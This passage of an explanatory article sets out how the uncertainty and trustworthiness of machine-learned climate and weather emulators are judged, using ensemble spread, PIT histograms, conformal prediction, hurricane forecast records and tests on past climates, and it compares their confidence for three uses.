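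The spread–error comparison looks at the spread directly. If the outcome behaves like one more member of an ensemble of N, then

average squared error of the ensemble mean = (1 + 1/N) × average variance of the ensemble

With five members and a variance of 1, the squared error of the ensemble mean should average 1.2. If it averages 2.4, the ensemble is too narrow or its mean is biased, and further checks are needed to distinguish the two.

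The probability integral transform (PIT) is the share of the ensemble that lies at or below the outcome. If a month was warmer than 80 per cent of the ensemble's values, its PIT value is 0.8. Over many months, a calibrated ensemble gives PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. If the ensemble is underdispersed, outcomes fall too often near or beyond its edges, so the histogram of PIT values is U-shaped and their variance exceeds 1/12. If it is overdispersed, the histogram has a hump in the middle and the variance is below 1/12.

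### The AIMIP ensemble and a physics-based ensemble

*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, by Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues at Boston University, applies both the division of variance and the PIT. The study compares five AIMIP models (ACE2.1, DLESyM, NeuralGCM-HRD and the two ArchesWeather models) with five physics-based atmosphere models, all run with observed sea temperatures. The table gives the variances of monthly temperature over land. The last column is calculated using a correction from the study's supplement. The correction is needed because each model's average comes from only five runs, so it still contains a fifth of the internal variability, which inflates the measured model uncertainty.

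| Ensemble | Internal variability | Model uncertainty, measured | Model uncertainty, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 1979–2014 | 2.37 K² | 0.73 K² | 0.26 K² |
| AI, sea 2 K warmer | 2.60 K² | 1.42 K² | 0.90 K² |
| Physics-based, 1979–2014 | 2.84 K² | 2.18 K² | 1.61 K² |

In the historical climate, the physics-based models disagree about three times as much as the AI models before the correction and about six times as much after it. Landsberg and colleagues think this is because the AI models all learned the seasonal cycle from ERA5. The AI models' agreement is probably justified for today's seasons, which ERA5 records well over most land, but it is weak evidence that they are right about any other climate.

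The AI models' disagreement roughly doubled over the warmer sea. Users would want this, since disagreement should grow where the training data no longer constrain the answer. But the increase is uncertain. When the team resampled the years and left out one model at a time, disagreement over the warmer sea ranged from 0.78 to 1.70 K², which slightly overlaps the historical range of 0.64 to 0.82 K². Much of the increase may therefore come from a single model.

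Even 1.42 K² is less than the physics-based models' disagreement about the present climate. Taken at face value, it would mean that the AI ensemble's predictions for an unobserved ocean are less uncertain than physics-based simulations of the recent past, although the AI models do not even agree on whether the land warms. Two choices in the calculation probably lower the figure. The main analysis excludes cBottle and MD-1.5, two of the three models whose land cooled, because their internal variability was unrealistically small. The team also subtracted each model's average over time at every location before comparing the models. If they did this separately for the warmed runs, the figure omits disagreement about the average warming, which most users of a projection would want to know first.

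The PIT results depend on the time scale. For monthly land temperature, the AI ensemble was underdispersed relative to ERA5, while the physics-based ensemble was overdispersed by a larger margin. (One sentence of the study states the rule about 1/12 the wrong way round, but its formula is correct.) When the team sorted the monthly PIT values into ten bins, which should each hold 10 per cent, the typical departure was 0.7 percentage points for the AI models and 1.3 for the physics-based ones. For annual averages, the physics-based models did better, with a typical departure of 0.2 points compared with 2.3 for the AI models.

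The annual result seems more relevant to climate change, because the seasons dominate the monthly result. The annual result also fits the earlier finding that some of these emulators warm the land too little. If land warms over the decades in ERA5 but not in an emulator, the emulator's yearly temperatures will cover too narrow a range.

These histograms pool all times, so they check whether the ensemble produces the right range of temperatures at a location but not whether it produces them at the right time, and an ensemble that swapped January and July would pass. The AI models also trained on the years used in this comparison. From 2015 to 2024 they were again underdispersed, but ten years were too few to establish by how much.

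The narrower range affects extremes. Averaged over global land, the temperature threshold for the hottest 1 per cent of months was more than 1 K higher in the physics-based ensemble than in the AI ensemble. Landsberg and colleagues attribute 86 per cent of this gap to forced variability, mainly stronger seasonal cycles in the physics-based models. Those models were overdispersed on monthly time scales, so the AI models' milder extremes are not necessarily less accurate.

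### Errors that all the models share

An ensemble can pass these checks in the present climate and still be far too narrow in a new one, because its members may all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose five models have no bias on average, each has an error variance σ² of 1 K², and the errors of any two have a correlation ρ of 0.8. Then

expected variance between the models = σ² · (1 − ρ) = 0.2

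variance of their mean's error = σ² · [ 1 + (5 − 1) · ρ ] / 5 = 0.84

Taking square roots gives a spread of 0.45 K and a typical error of the mean of 0.92 K, so the spread understates the error by about half. An analyst who treated the models as independent would divide the variance of 0.2 by five, take the square root, and report a standard error of 0.2 K, less than a quarter of the real one. Adding more models would hardly help, because the variance of the mean's error can never fall below 0.8.

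The correlation between models' errors cannot be estimated from the ensemble alone. A variance of 0.2 between models could come from independent errors with a variance of 0.2, errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, or errors with a variance of 10 and a correlation of 0.98. Distinguishing these cases requires outcomes or knowledge of how the models were built.

The way the AIMIP models were built makes a high correlation likely. They all learned from ERA5, so they can all reproduce its errors, such as doubtful rainfall where observations are sparse. None takes carbon dioxide as an input, so any of them may attribute part of its effect to the sea. None was trained on examples of a much warmer ocean. Some also share parts. ArchesWeatherGen starts from the output of ArchesWeather and adds a random correction, so the two models don't provide independent evidence.

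Physics-based models share errors too, as their excessive warming high above the tropics suggests. But their developers chose different formulas for clouds and tuned them separately, and their equations of motion do not come from the climate record, so a gap in that record is less likely to bias them all in the same direction.

Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If two models predict values 4 K apart for the same quantity, we know without a reference model or an observation that at least one is wrong by 2 K or more, even if they share some errors. When the sea was made 4 K warmer, land warmed by more than 4 K in NeuralGCM and cooled in ACE2.1, so at least one of them must be off by more than 2 K.

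### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers have argued about the opposite case, in which all the models agree. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked when agreement makes a prediction likely to be true, increases confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure. If at least one model in the ensemble gets the question right, a prediction on which all the models agree must be true. Scientists could argue that their ensemble meets this condition by showing that it covers the whole range of plausible models, or that similar ensembles have usually contained a correct one.

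Parker also considered Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns majority votes. If five models are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time.

Parker concluded that scientists could not show that such conditions held for the climate models of the day, so agreement on an open question about future climate did not justify much more confidence. She called this disappointing but added that the expectation of a warmer world is well founded on other grounds. Gluck (2023), in *Robustness of Climate Models*, explains part of the difficulty. Climate ensembles consist of whatever models groups happen to have built, many of which share code, and nobody knows where the range of plausible models ends.

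A reply comes from Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, who argues that agreement needs very little independence to count as evidence. In Dethier's example, ten models agree on a hypothesis. Each is only 1.5 times as likely to support it if it is true as if it is false, and shared error explains the agreement five times better than the truth does. Starting from even odds,

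new odds = 1.5¹⁰ × 1/5 ≈ 11.5

so the hypothesis is now about 92 per cent probable. Flawed models can provide strong evidence, on this view, as long as they are not worse than chance. Dethier thinks that developers would have noticed if they were.

The algebra is right, but the result depends heavily on the fivefold penalty. Ten copies of one model provide no more evidence than one copy, so the final odds should be 1.5, which requires a penalty of about 38. The example's assumptions, which Dethier calls overly pessimistic, could easily be too optimistic for ten emulators trained on the same 36 years. With emulators, we can also be less sure that somebody would have noticed a model worse than chance, because most of the vetting takes place in the climate they were trained on.

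Dethier agrees with Parker about a different kind of question, which is how large a change will be. If every model puts climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide) between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees, every model also puts it between 1 and 5. The models agree on both ranges, so agreement cannot favour one over the other. An analyst has to use the distribution of results within the range, which again raises the problem of shared error. Agreement may therefore help to settle whether land warms over a warmer sea, but not whether it warms by 5 or 6 degrees.

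The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd proposes looking at why the models agree. In Lloyd's account, confidence starts with a "causal core", an independently supported mechanism that the models share, and extends to their predictions. Gluck argues that Parker and Lloyd are answering different questions and that both are right. In Gluck's example, agreement among three election forecasts that differ only in how they weigh economic growth adds little support. Agreement among forecasts based on the economy, the candidates' popularity and cultural factors adds much more. But anyone who wants to reuse a model at the next election needs evidence that its account of what moves voters is correct.

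A climate projection describes conditions that haven't happened yet, so Lloyd's question about what agreeing models have in common is more useful here. Physics-based models agree that land warms more than the sea, and the behaviour of moist air explains why. Pure emulators most obviously share a training record, which supports their agreement only about conditions like those it contains. For other conditions, tests that change one input at a time can provide some support.

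### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction uses models' past errors to set the width of an interval, without explaining why the models err. It works with any model, however bad, and has a mathematical guarantee. The following steps produce an interval that should contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time.

1. Withhold some cases from training, say 99, and compute the size of the model's error on each.
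2. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest.
3. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability.

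A changing climate breaks this condition. If errors grow with warming, the new error is more likely to be among the largest. If the errors follow a bell curve and their typical size doubles, the 90 per cent interval contains the outcome only about 59 per cent of the time, and no one could detect this from the calibration data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not hold for each input separately or control extrapolation beyond the calibration data. Even without climate change, an interval that is right 90 per cent of the time overall may fail on most of the hottest days.

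A weighted version can repair some shifts. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case the weight

w(x) = probability of input x in the new conditions / probability of x in the calibration data

so that cases resembling the new conditions count for more. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90 per cent intervals contained the outcome 90.2 per cent of the time on similar data, but only 82.2 per cent after the team shifted the mix of inputs. Weighting restored the figure to 90.8 per cent.

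The team created the shift in that experiment, so they knew the correct weights. The method makes three assumptions that are doubtful for a future climate. First, the rule that connects inputs to outcomes must stay the same, which fails if carbon dioxide changes the outcome and is not among the inputs. Second, the weights must be known, or estimated well from many examples of the new inputs. Third, every new input must have been possible in the calibration data. For an ocean 4 K warmer everywhere, the denominator is zero, and no weighting of the observed years can make up for it.

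Large weights cause trouble before that point. If 10 of 100 calibration cases have a weight of 10 and the rest have 0.1, the set is worth only about 12 equally weighted cases. Once the new case carries more than a tenth of the total weight, a 90 per cent interval becomes infinitely wide, which is useless for planning but avoids false precision.

Detailed maps make the problem worse, as Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, prove for a simple case. A quantity on a grid of p points drifts at a constant rate, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1 at each point. If it drifts by an amount d between calibration and use, the two sets of conditions differ by

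distance = 2Φ( d · √(2p) / 2 ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The distance is 0 when the conditions cannot be told apart and 1 when they never overlap. An earlier theorem lowers the guaranteed coverage by roughly this distance. For a drift of only a tenth of a standard deviation, the formula gives the following.

| Grid points | Distance | Guaranteed coverage of a 90% interval |
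|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | about 84% |
| 100 | 0.52 | about 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | none |

Without the guarantee, the intervals may still work, but nothing ensures that they will. Neighbouring points in a real atmosphere also vary together, so a map contains far fewer independent values than grid points. Even so, Stiller and colleagues sensibly advise calibrating only for the region of interest. Their weighted method met its target in their main experiments, but its guarantee covers only linear equations, and the atmosphere's equations are nonlinear. Adaptive methods, which widen the intervals after each miss, require the true error at every step, which is unavailable for a projection.

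Some evidence suggests that conformal intervals can keep roughly their intended coverage under moderate warming. Harris and Sriver (2024), in *Quantifying uncertainty in climate projections with conformal ensembles*, treated one physics-based model at a time as the truth and predicted it from the others, which for average temperature meant 30 models. They calibrated on 2007 to 2024 and tested on 2024 to 2099 under a middle emission scenario. Intervals meant to cover 90 per cent of outcomes covered 83 to 98 per cent, depending on the variable, the way of combining models and the scoring rule. With one scoring rule, temperature coverage fell sharply after about 2070.

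These results are better than the theory guarantees. The method assumes that the relation between the models and reality stays roughly stable, but this test used another physics-based model in place of reality, and that model may share the others' errors. The predictions also started from physics-based simulations of the future, so the test provides little evidence about emulators trained only on data from the past.

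### Thousands of runs from one emulator

*Huge Ensembles Part II* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) used fast emulators to start 7,424 forecasts on each day of summer 2023, partly to study the statistics and causes of extreme weather. An ensemble of this size greatly reduces sampling error. An ensemble of 50 has a 95 per cent chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand event. Among 7,424 independent members, the event would occur about seven times, which is enough to estimate its probability to within roughly 37 per cent. With 50,000 members, the margin falls to about 14 per cent.

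But the estimate approaches the event's frequency in the emulator, which may differ from its frequency in the world. For rare events, the two can differ greatly even when the emulator's error is small. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve and an emulator's standard deviation is 10 per cent too small. A heatwave that occurs once in 1,000 years in the world will occur about once in 3,400 years in the emulator, and extra runs will only make the wrong figure more precise. An error of that size is realistic. In the study by Landsberg and colleagues, the standard deviation of internal variability over land was about 9 per cent smaller in the AI models than in the physics-based models, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

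Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, checked whether an emulator produced heatwaves at the right frequency. They used PlaSim, a simplified physics-based model fast enough to simulate 50,000 summers, and trained an emulator on 100 years of its output. They ran the emulator 50,000 times and compared its week-long heatwaves over France and the American Midwest with PlaSim's. The emulator got both the average and the variability wrong, and its estimates were wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. For France, its estimate was right for heatwaves that occur about once in 2,000 years, but only because the two models' return-period curves happened to cross there, so that match was not evidence that its other estimates were right.

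The same emulator was very useful for choosing which simulations to continue. The team ran 400 PlaSim simulations at once and paused them at set times. The program copied those that the emulator forecast were heading for a heatwave and stopped others. It then corrected for the copying when calculating the final probability. The results matched the 50,000 PlaSim summers, while 400 ordinary simulations gave reliable estimates only for return times of up to about 50 years. For the rarest events, the method needed between a tenth and a hundredth of the usual computing, depending on the region and the measure.

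The method works because PlaSim produces every heatwave, and the emulator's forecasts only guide which simulations the program copies. If the emulator forecasts badly, the program copies the wrong simulations and wastes computing time, but its estimates of PlaSim's heatwave probabilities remain unbiased. Lancelin and colleagues tested the method only in an unchanging climate, and they leave open how closely PlaSim's rare heatwaves match real ones.

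## Keeping a forecast record and deciding what a model may be used for

Every check described so far is a substitute for comparing a prediction with what later happens. Hurricane forecasters can make that comparison within days. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes a database of the errors in its forecasts since 1970, and it now scores machine-learned models by the same rules.

### How the National Hurricane Center scores forecasts

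The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the centre checks its forecasts. The centre issues a forecast for each storm every six hours, covering the next five days, and keeps it as issued. After the season, analysts use all the available observations to reconstruct where each storm went and how strong it was. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the reconstructed one. To compare models, the centre uses only the times when every model made a forecast. Otherwise a model that was offline during the most erratic storm would get a lower average error.

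Errors also depend on how predictable the storms were, so the centre measures them against a baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for tracks, CLIPER5, extrapolates from the storm's current motion and the paths of past storms, and uses no information about the current atmosphere. A similar baseline for intensity helps separate forecasting skill from how hard a season's storms were to predict. In 2025, the centre's five-day forecasts of Atlantic wind speed were wrong by 20.4 knots on average, compared with 13.6 knots over the previous five years. But an unusually high share of storms strengthened rapidly that season, and the baseline error nearly doubled, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots. Skill relative to the baseline therefore rose from 32 to 46 per cent.

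### Two seasons of Google DeepMind's cyclone model

The centre first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. The table gives the average track errors for that season in nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres).

| Basin and lead time | DeepMind | Official forecast | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 26.4 | 31.1 | 88.8 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 66.5 | 81.4 | 293.5 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 173.1 | 168.5 | 428.8 |
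| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 27.5 | 27.3 | 71.6 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 45.3 | 52.6 | 230.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 87.3 | 111.9 | 403.7 |

DeepMind's model and the official forecast were both far better than the baseline, but it is less clear which of the two to prefer. The five-day Atlantic figures come from only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same storm a few hours apart, so a difference of 4.6 miles is too small to show which was better. In the eastern Pacific, the model's five-day error was 22 per cent smaller, which is more impressive, but that figure comes from just 49 forecasts. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones, because the model was not yet available.

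The official forecast is also not fully independent of DeepMind's model. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that NHC began incorporating the model into its official forecasts in 2025, so some of their accuracy may come from the model.

DeepMind's hurricane model has done even better in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at NHC. The model's track errors were smaller than those of the official forecasts by as much as 30 per cent at five days. Hurricane Isaias hit Destin, Florida, in October. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days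 ahead, while the European and American physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least a day late and too far west. This is consistent with the two seasons of results, though one storm is weak evidence by itself.

Average error doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from run to run, which matters to people planning an evacuation. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest track errors but shifted erratically between runs, while NHC's moved steadily east. NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency, according to Local 10. A planner who has to decide once whether to evacuate may reasonably prefer the steadier forecast.

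DeepMind's record on intensity is good but less remarkable. In 2025 its three-day error in the Atlantic equalled the official forecast's, at 14.6 knots, and in the eastern Pacific its error was larger (12.9 knots against 10.5). These errors are still much smaller than the weak winds of the ensemble models discussed earlier would lead one to expect. A likely reason is the training data. Nature's *熱帯低気圧をAIで予報する*, a summary in Japanese, says that the developers of WeatherNext Cyclones, Google's cyclone system, combined global analyses with a database of past cyclones.

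The scorer is not entirely independent. Google's engineers worked closely with scientists at NHC and Colorado State University to develop the model, according to Michigan Public (2025), and one author of the verification report works at Colorado State. NHC also has an interest in its own forecasters looking good. But it set its method and baselines before the model existed, and in its tables it prints in bold every model error smaller than its forecasters' error. These practices leave little room to favour either the model or the forecasters.

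### ECMWF's model and the limits of a correction made afterwards

ECMWF runs its machine-learned model, AIFS, operationally alongside its physics-based one. In the 2025 hurricane season, AIFS predicted storm tracks better than the physics-based model but had no skill in predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

Machine learning may not be the main cause of the poor intensity forecasts, because ECMWF's physics-based model hardly did better. Its five-day error was 35.3 knots in the Atlantic, compared with 37.3 for the baseline, and in the eastern Pacific it did worse than the baseline. The machine-learned and physics-based models are both global, and a coarse grid blurs a cyclone's core in either kind of model.

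In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut AIFS's intensity error to a third of its previous size when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms. Those storms had already happened, so the result is not a forecast record. The correction also applies only to the single forecast, while professional forecasters rely more on the ensemble. A season of corrected forecasts, archived before the storms arrive, would show fairly quickly whether the correction works on new storms.

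### Fifty years of physics-based projections

Climate projections cannot build up a record this way, but the oldest are now old enough to score. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed each one's publication. Ten were consistent with the observations.

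A projection can fail this comparison because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because its makers guessed wrongly how much people would emit. To separate the two, the team calculated how much warming each projection implied for a given amount of forcing:

implied response = F₂ₓ · ΔT / ΔF

ΔT is the warming over the period, ΔF is the change in forcing in watts per square metre, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. Suppose a modeller assumed that forcing would rise by 2 watts per square metre and projected 1 K of warming. If forcing actually rose by 1.5 and the world warmed by 0.75 K, the projection was a third too high. But the implied response to doubled carbon dioxide is 1.85 K in both cases, so the model got the response to forcing right and the error came from the assumed forcing.

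With this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known projection whose match improved is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. It projected about 50 per cent too much warming, mainly because it assumed methane and other gases would increase faster than they did.

This is strong evidence, because nobody could have tuned a 1988 model to the temperatures of 2010. But it covers only global temperature, so it does not show that the same models can predict rainfall over Spain, and a few of the early ones were too simple to represent individual regions. It is also not evidence for an emulator trained on the weather of those decades, because the emulator learned from the outcomes that the older models had to predict.

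### Tests on ancient climates

The warming of the past few decades is small compared with the changes people want models to project, but larger changes have happened before. At the Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of North America and carbon dioxide was about a third lower than before industrialisation. Researchers estimate the temperature then from chemical traces in sediments and ice. *Glacial cooling and climate sensitivity revisited* (Tierney, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) puts the global cooling at about 6 °C.

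Modellers can test a climate model by setting its ice sheets, greenhouse gases and orbit to their glacial values. Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2021) did this with CESM2, whose atmosphere model, CAM6, is the one CAMulator imitates. The simulated climate cooled by more than 11 °C. They traced the excess cooling to how the model's clouds respond and concluded that CESM2's high climate sensitivity, above 5 °C, is incompatible with the glacial evidence. CESM2 reproduces the recent climate well, so they would not have found this problem from the modern record alone.

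The test has a weakness, because the estimate of 6 °C combines sparse traces with a model. This could explain an error of half a degree, but 5 °C is too large.

### The dispute over models that warm strongly

CESM2 was one of the high-sensitivity CMIP6 models mentioned earlier, which climate scientists gave less weight. In August 2026, *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official* (Aris, 2026) reported that the discarded models had been right, but the study behind the article makes a more modest claim.

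Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future*, estimate the transient climate response (TCR). This is how much the world has warmed by the time carbon dioxide doubles, if it rises by 1 per cent a year. CMIP6 models range from 1.3 to 3 K. Researchers narrow the range by fitting a line across the models,

TCR = a + b · (simulated warming trend)

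and then inserting the observed trend. Earlier studies that did this nearly all excluded the models that warm fastest.

Gyuleva and colleagues argue that natural variability had slowed the observed warming, most of all between 1981 and 2014, the period one of those studies used. They trained a regression on simulated temperature maps to estimate how much variability added or removed each year, and subtracted that amount from the observations. For 1981 to 2014, this raised the warming trend by only 0.026 K per decade but the estimated TCR by 0.21 K. An error of 0.01 K per decade in the trend therefore shifts the estimated TCR by about 0.08 K.

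Their other evidence comes from satellites that have measured sunlight and heat radiation at the top of the atmosphere since 2001. In models with a high TCR, the Earth absorbs more sunlight as it warms and loses more heat to space. The observed trends resemble those models, with a best TCR estimate of 2.4 K. Combining both kinds of evidence, the team gives a range of 1.9 to 2.6 K. The last assessment by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gave 1.2 to 2.4 K.

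The study concludes only that strong-warming models have become harder to rule out. Most of them still fail part of the test. Even with variability removed and both trends taken from 2001 to 2024, just one family of models matched both the temperature and radiation trends. The method also fails if all the models share an error in the trend used to judge them, and Eos mentions two possible sources of such an error, the pattern of sea temperatures and the effects of aerosols. Drew Shindell, a climate scientist at Duke University quoted by Aris, is not yet convinced that radiation trends are a good way to judge models. Gyuleva also wants confirmation from other evidence.

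Aris's headline figure of 3.25 °C of warming by 2100 needs particular care. It comes from raising an existing estimate of 2.6 °C by a quarter. The increase applies to the whole estimate, including the roughly 1.4 °C of warming that has already happened, which a change of model can't alter.

The glacial result and the new range conflict less than they seem to. CESM2's eventual warming is too high, but its TCR is about 2 K, which is inside the range. A model can be wrong about warming over thousands of years and still be acceptable for projections of this century.

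The misleading period in this dispute, 1981 to 2014, is almost exactly the AIMIP training period. The AIMIP models receive observed sea temperatures, so the slower warming does not bias them directly, but it could bias an emulator that learned to predict the ocean from those years. The regression that removes variability is also a machine-learned model, trained on simulations and then applied to the real world. Gyuleva and colleagues acknowledge that this may introduce an unknown bias.

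### What emulators can do to earn a record

Weather emulators can build a
 record in the same way as any other forecast, and some already have a better one than physics-based models. For climate, a developer could publish an emulator today, leave its weights unchanged and score it every year against new observations. An AIMIP model needs sea temperatures as input, so the scorer would supply the observed ones afterwards, much as Hausfather and colleagues corrected for actual emissions.

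A forecast record would take a long time to reveal an error in the warming trend. Land in ERA5 warmed by about 0.28 K per decade, so an emulator with half the right trend falls behind by 0.014 K a year. If its yearly difference from ERA5 also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 K, the formula for the standard error of a trend gives about 14 years before the shortfall exceeds two standard errors. The emulator would be obsolete by then, but the result would still help in judging the method that produced it, as results for the projections from the 1970s and 1980s did.

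Emulators mostly can't be used for ancient climates yet, as Gavin points out. There is no six-hourly record of an ice age to train them on, and the AIMIP models have no input for carbon dioxide or ice sheets. Developers could train an emulator on a physics-based simulation of the glacial climate, but if the emulator then produced 6 °C of cooling, that result would be due mostly to the simulation.

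The statistical approach in the TCR dispute needs a varied set of models whose response to carbon dioxide is known. The AIMIP models have no such response, and they all learned from the same record, so a line fitted through them would mean little.

### Standards for evaluating emulators

Most of the slow ways of building confidence in emulators are unavailable, so confidence depends more on how people test them. Ullrich and colleagues make five recommendations for comprehensive, standardised and independent evaluation. They reason that a machine-learned model's code often does not contain the physical principles behind a climate's response, so its developers have to build up evidence that it behaves consistently with the physical system.

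Open outputs and open weights allow different tests. AIMIP published the simulations of all eight models, which let researchers at Boston University check the ensemble's spread. To find out whether ACE2-ERA5 relied on carbon dioxide as a shortcut, the Chicago team had to rerun the model with the gas held fixed, which is impossible with outputs alone. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced that Google was opening its cyclone model, so outsiders can now try experiments like removing water vapour from a storm.

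The Boston and Chicago groups had no model in AIMIP, but Ai2 both leads the project and submitted a model to it. Ai2's staff reported that their own model cooled the land, which is to their credit, but a user shouldn't have to depend on the developer's candour.

A withheld period works only if the organisers fix it before anyone sees the results, and it becomes a weaker test each time it is used. AIMIP set aside 2015 to 2024 in advance. Now that the scores for those years are public, developers will keep the designs that do well on them, which is the objection Oreskes and colleagues raised to such tests. Later phases will need years that had not happened when the developers froze their models.

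Developers should also report the versions that failed. Suppose a bad design has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If a team tries 20 such designs independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A reader who sees only the successful version of a model will take its score as strong evidence. Clark and colleagues set a good example by reporting a sudden warming in year 506 of one of their runs, which they could not explain. Chapman and colleagues likewise reported the growing rainfall correction in CAMulator. Without these reports, other groups would have had no reason to look for either fault.

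### Positions on what emulators are for

Gavin Schmidt wrote on RealClimate in November 2026 that none of the current emulators is a real climate model yet. His reasons are that they respond unreliably to a warmer ocean, have no sensitivity to carbon dioxide or to almost any forcing except sea temperature, can't be tested on ancient climates, and don't explain why anything changes. But he considers emulation a success for tuning physics-based models, filling in scenarios between existing simulations, working out the causes of past changes, forecasting, and enlarging ensembles.

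Some developers already distinguish between uses of their models. Henn, of Ai2, writes that responding correctly to unseen conditions is essential for projecting climate change but may matter less for other uses, such as sampling climate risks during the training period. Google's Kochkov and colleagues say in the published version of their NeuralGCM paper that the model does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. Google's stronger claims concern weather. Google DeepMind says its cyclone forecasts can give an extra day of warning, and the hurricane record makes that believable.

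Henn and Schmidt disagree about what comes next. Henn expects that simulations from physics-based models, together with new methods designed for AI, could train emulators to handle emissions outside their training data. Schmidt expects physics-based models to remain necessary, partly because a correct number without an explanation is of limited use to a scientist. Both could be right if emulators continue to be trained on physics-based simulations, which is how the most successful ones so far learned to respond to carbon dioxide.

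Luca Schmidt and colleagues suggest that researchers ask whether an emulator can provide the data their question needs, whether its performance is trustworthy, and whether they can run it. They separate emulators that replicate a physics-based model from those that add something, such as finer detail or new emission scenarios. A researcher can test a replica with the same diagnostics as the original model. The additions are often the reason for wanting an emulator, but they are harder to check because the original model has no matching output to compare them with.

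They think physics-based simulators are better suited than emulators to what-if experiments. They also warn against using emulators to fill gaps in regions with few observations, many of them in the Global South, because an emulator may reproduce or amplify the errors in its training data there. Their suggestion to use emulators to plan physics-based simulations seems especially sensible. An emulator can run thousands of experiments with little computing power to find where a few more physics-based simulations would reduce uncertainty most. Even if those simulations turn out to be poorly chosen, their results are still sound.

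rasmus (2026), in *AI/ML climate magic?*, argues on similar grounds that machine learning should complement older statistical methods for adding local detail to projections and should not replace them, because the two rest on different assumptions.

### Whether emulators lack a sensitivity to carbon dioxide

Schmidt's remark about carbon dioxide is correct for the eight AIMIP models, but it is too strong as a statement about all current emulators. ACE is the clearest counterexample.

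ACE2-SOM has a climate sensitivity by the ordinary definition, because its slab ocean can warm and it reproduced the withheld climate of tripled carbon dioxide. It reached the correct final state, but too quickly. ACE2S-SHiELD+, whose sea temperature is prescribed, also got the speed of the atmosphere's adjustment right. ACE2-ERA5 responds too strongly to carbon dioxide.

A narrower version of the remark still holds. The emulators that responded realistically were trained on SHiELD, so they share any error in SHiELD's sensitivity. No emulator has yet produced a credible sensitivity from observations alone, so emulators cannot help decide between a TCR of 1.8 K and one of 2.25 K.

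### Three uses compared

The table applies the checks to three uses. The column on tracks covers Google DeepMind's model unless another is named, and the other two columns mainly cover emulators trained on ERA5.

| Check | Five-day cyclone track | Large ensemble of the recent climate | Land warming over a 4 K warmer sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | Small, because the winds that steer storms are familiar | Small | Large |
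| Withheld data | Passed on the storms of 2025 | Mixed, with land about 1 K too cool after 2014 in three of eight models | Uninformative, because the withheld years warmed too little |
| Physics-based reference | Unnecessary | Mixed, with good averages but some wrong heatwave frequencies | Failed by three of eight models, whose land cools |
| Cause and effect | Passed by Pangu-Weather | Mixed, with too little effect of past rain on land | Failed by ACE2-ERA5 in a related test |
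| Conservation laws | Minor over five days | Useful if developers publish the size of the corrections | Uninformative, because ACE2 conserves water and still cools the land |
| Ensemble spread | Good for Isaias, a single storm | Too narrow for yearly averages | Models disagree about the direction of change |
| Forecast record | Two seasons, mostly level with or ahead of the official forecast | None | Impossible |
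| Confidence warranted | High | High for averages in a model that passes, low for rare extremes | Low |

Counting the passes in each column would be a mistake, because the tests don't matter equally for every use. The cyclone forecasts deserve high confidence almost entirely because of their record, which tests the intended use directly. If DeepMind's model slightly violated a conservation law, an emergency planner would have no reason to stop using its tracks. But the record covers only tracks and ordinary intensities, so it doesn't justify the same confidence for a storm stronger than any in the training data. The record also applies only to the versions that made the forecasts, so a major update should run alongside the old version for a season before anyone relies on it alone.

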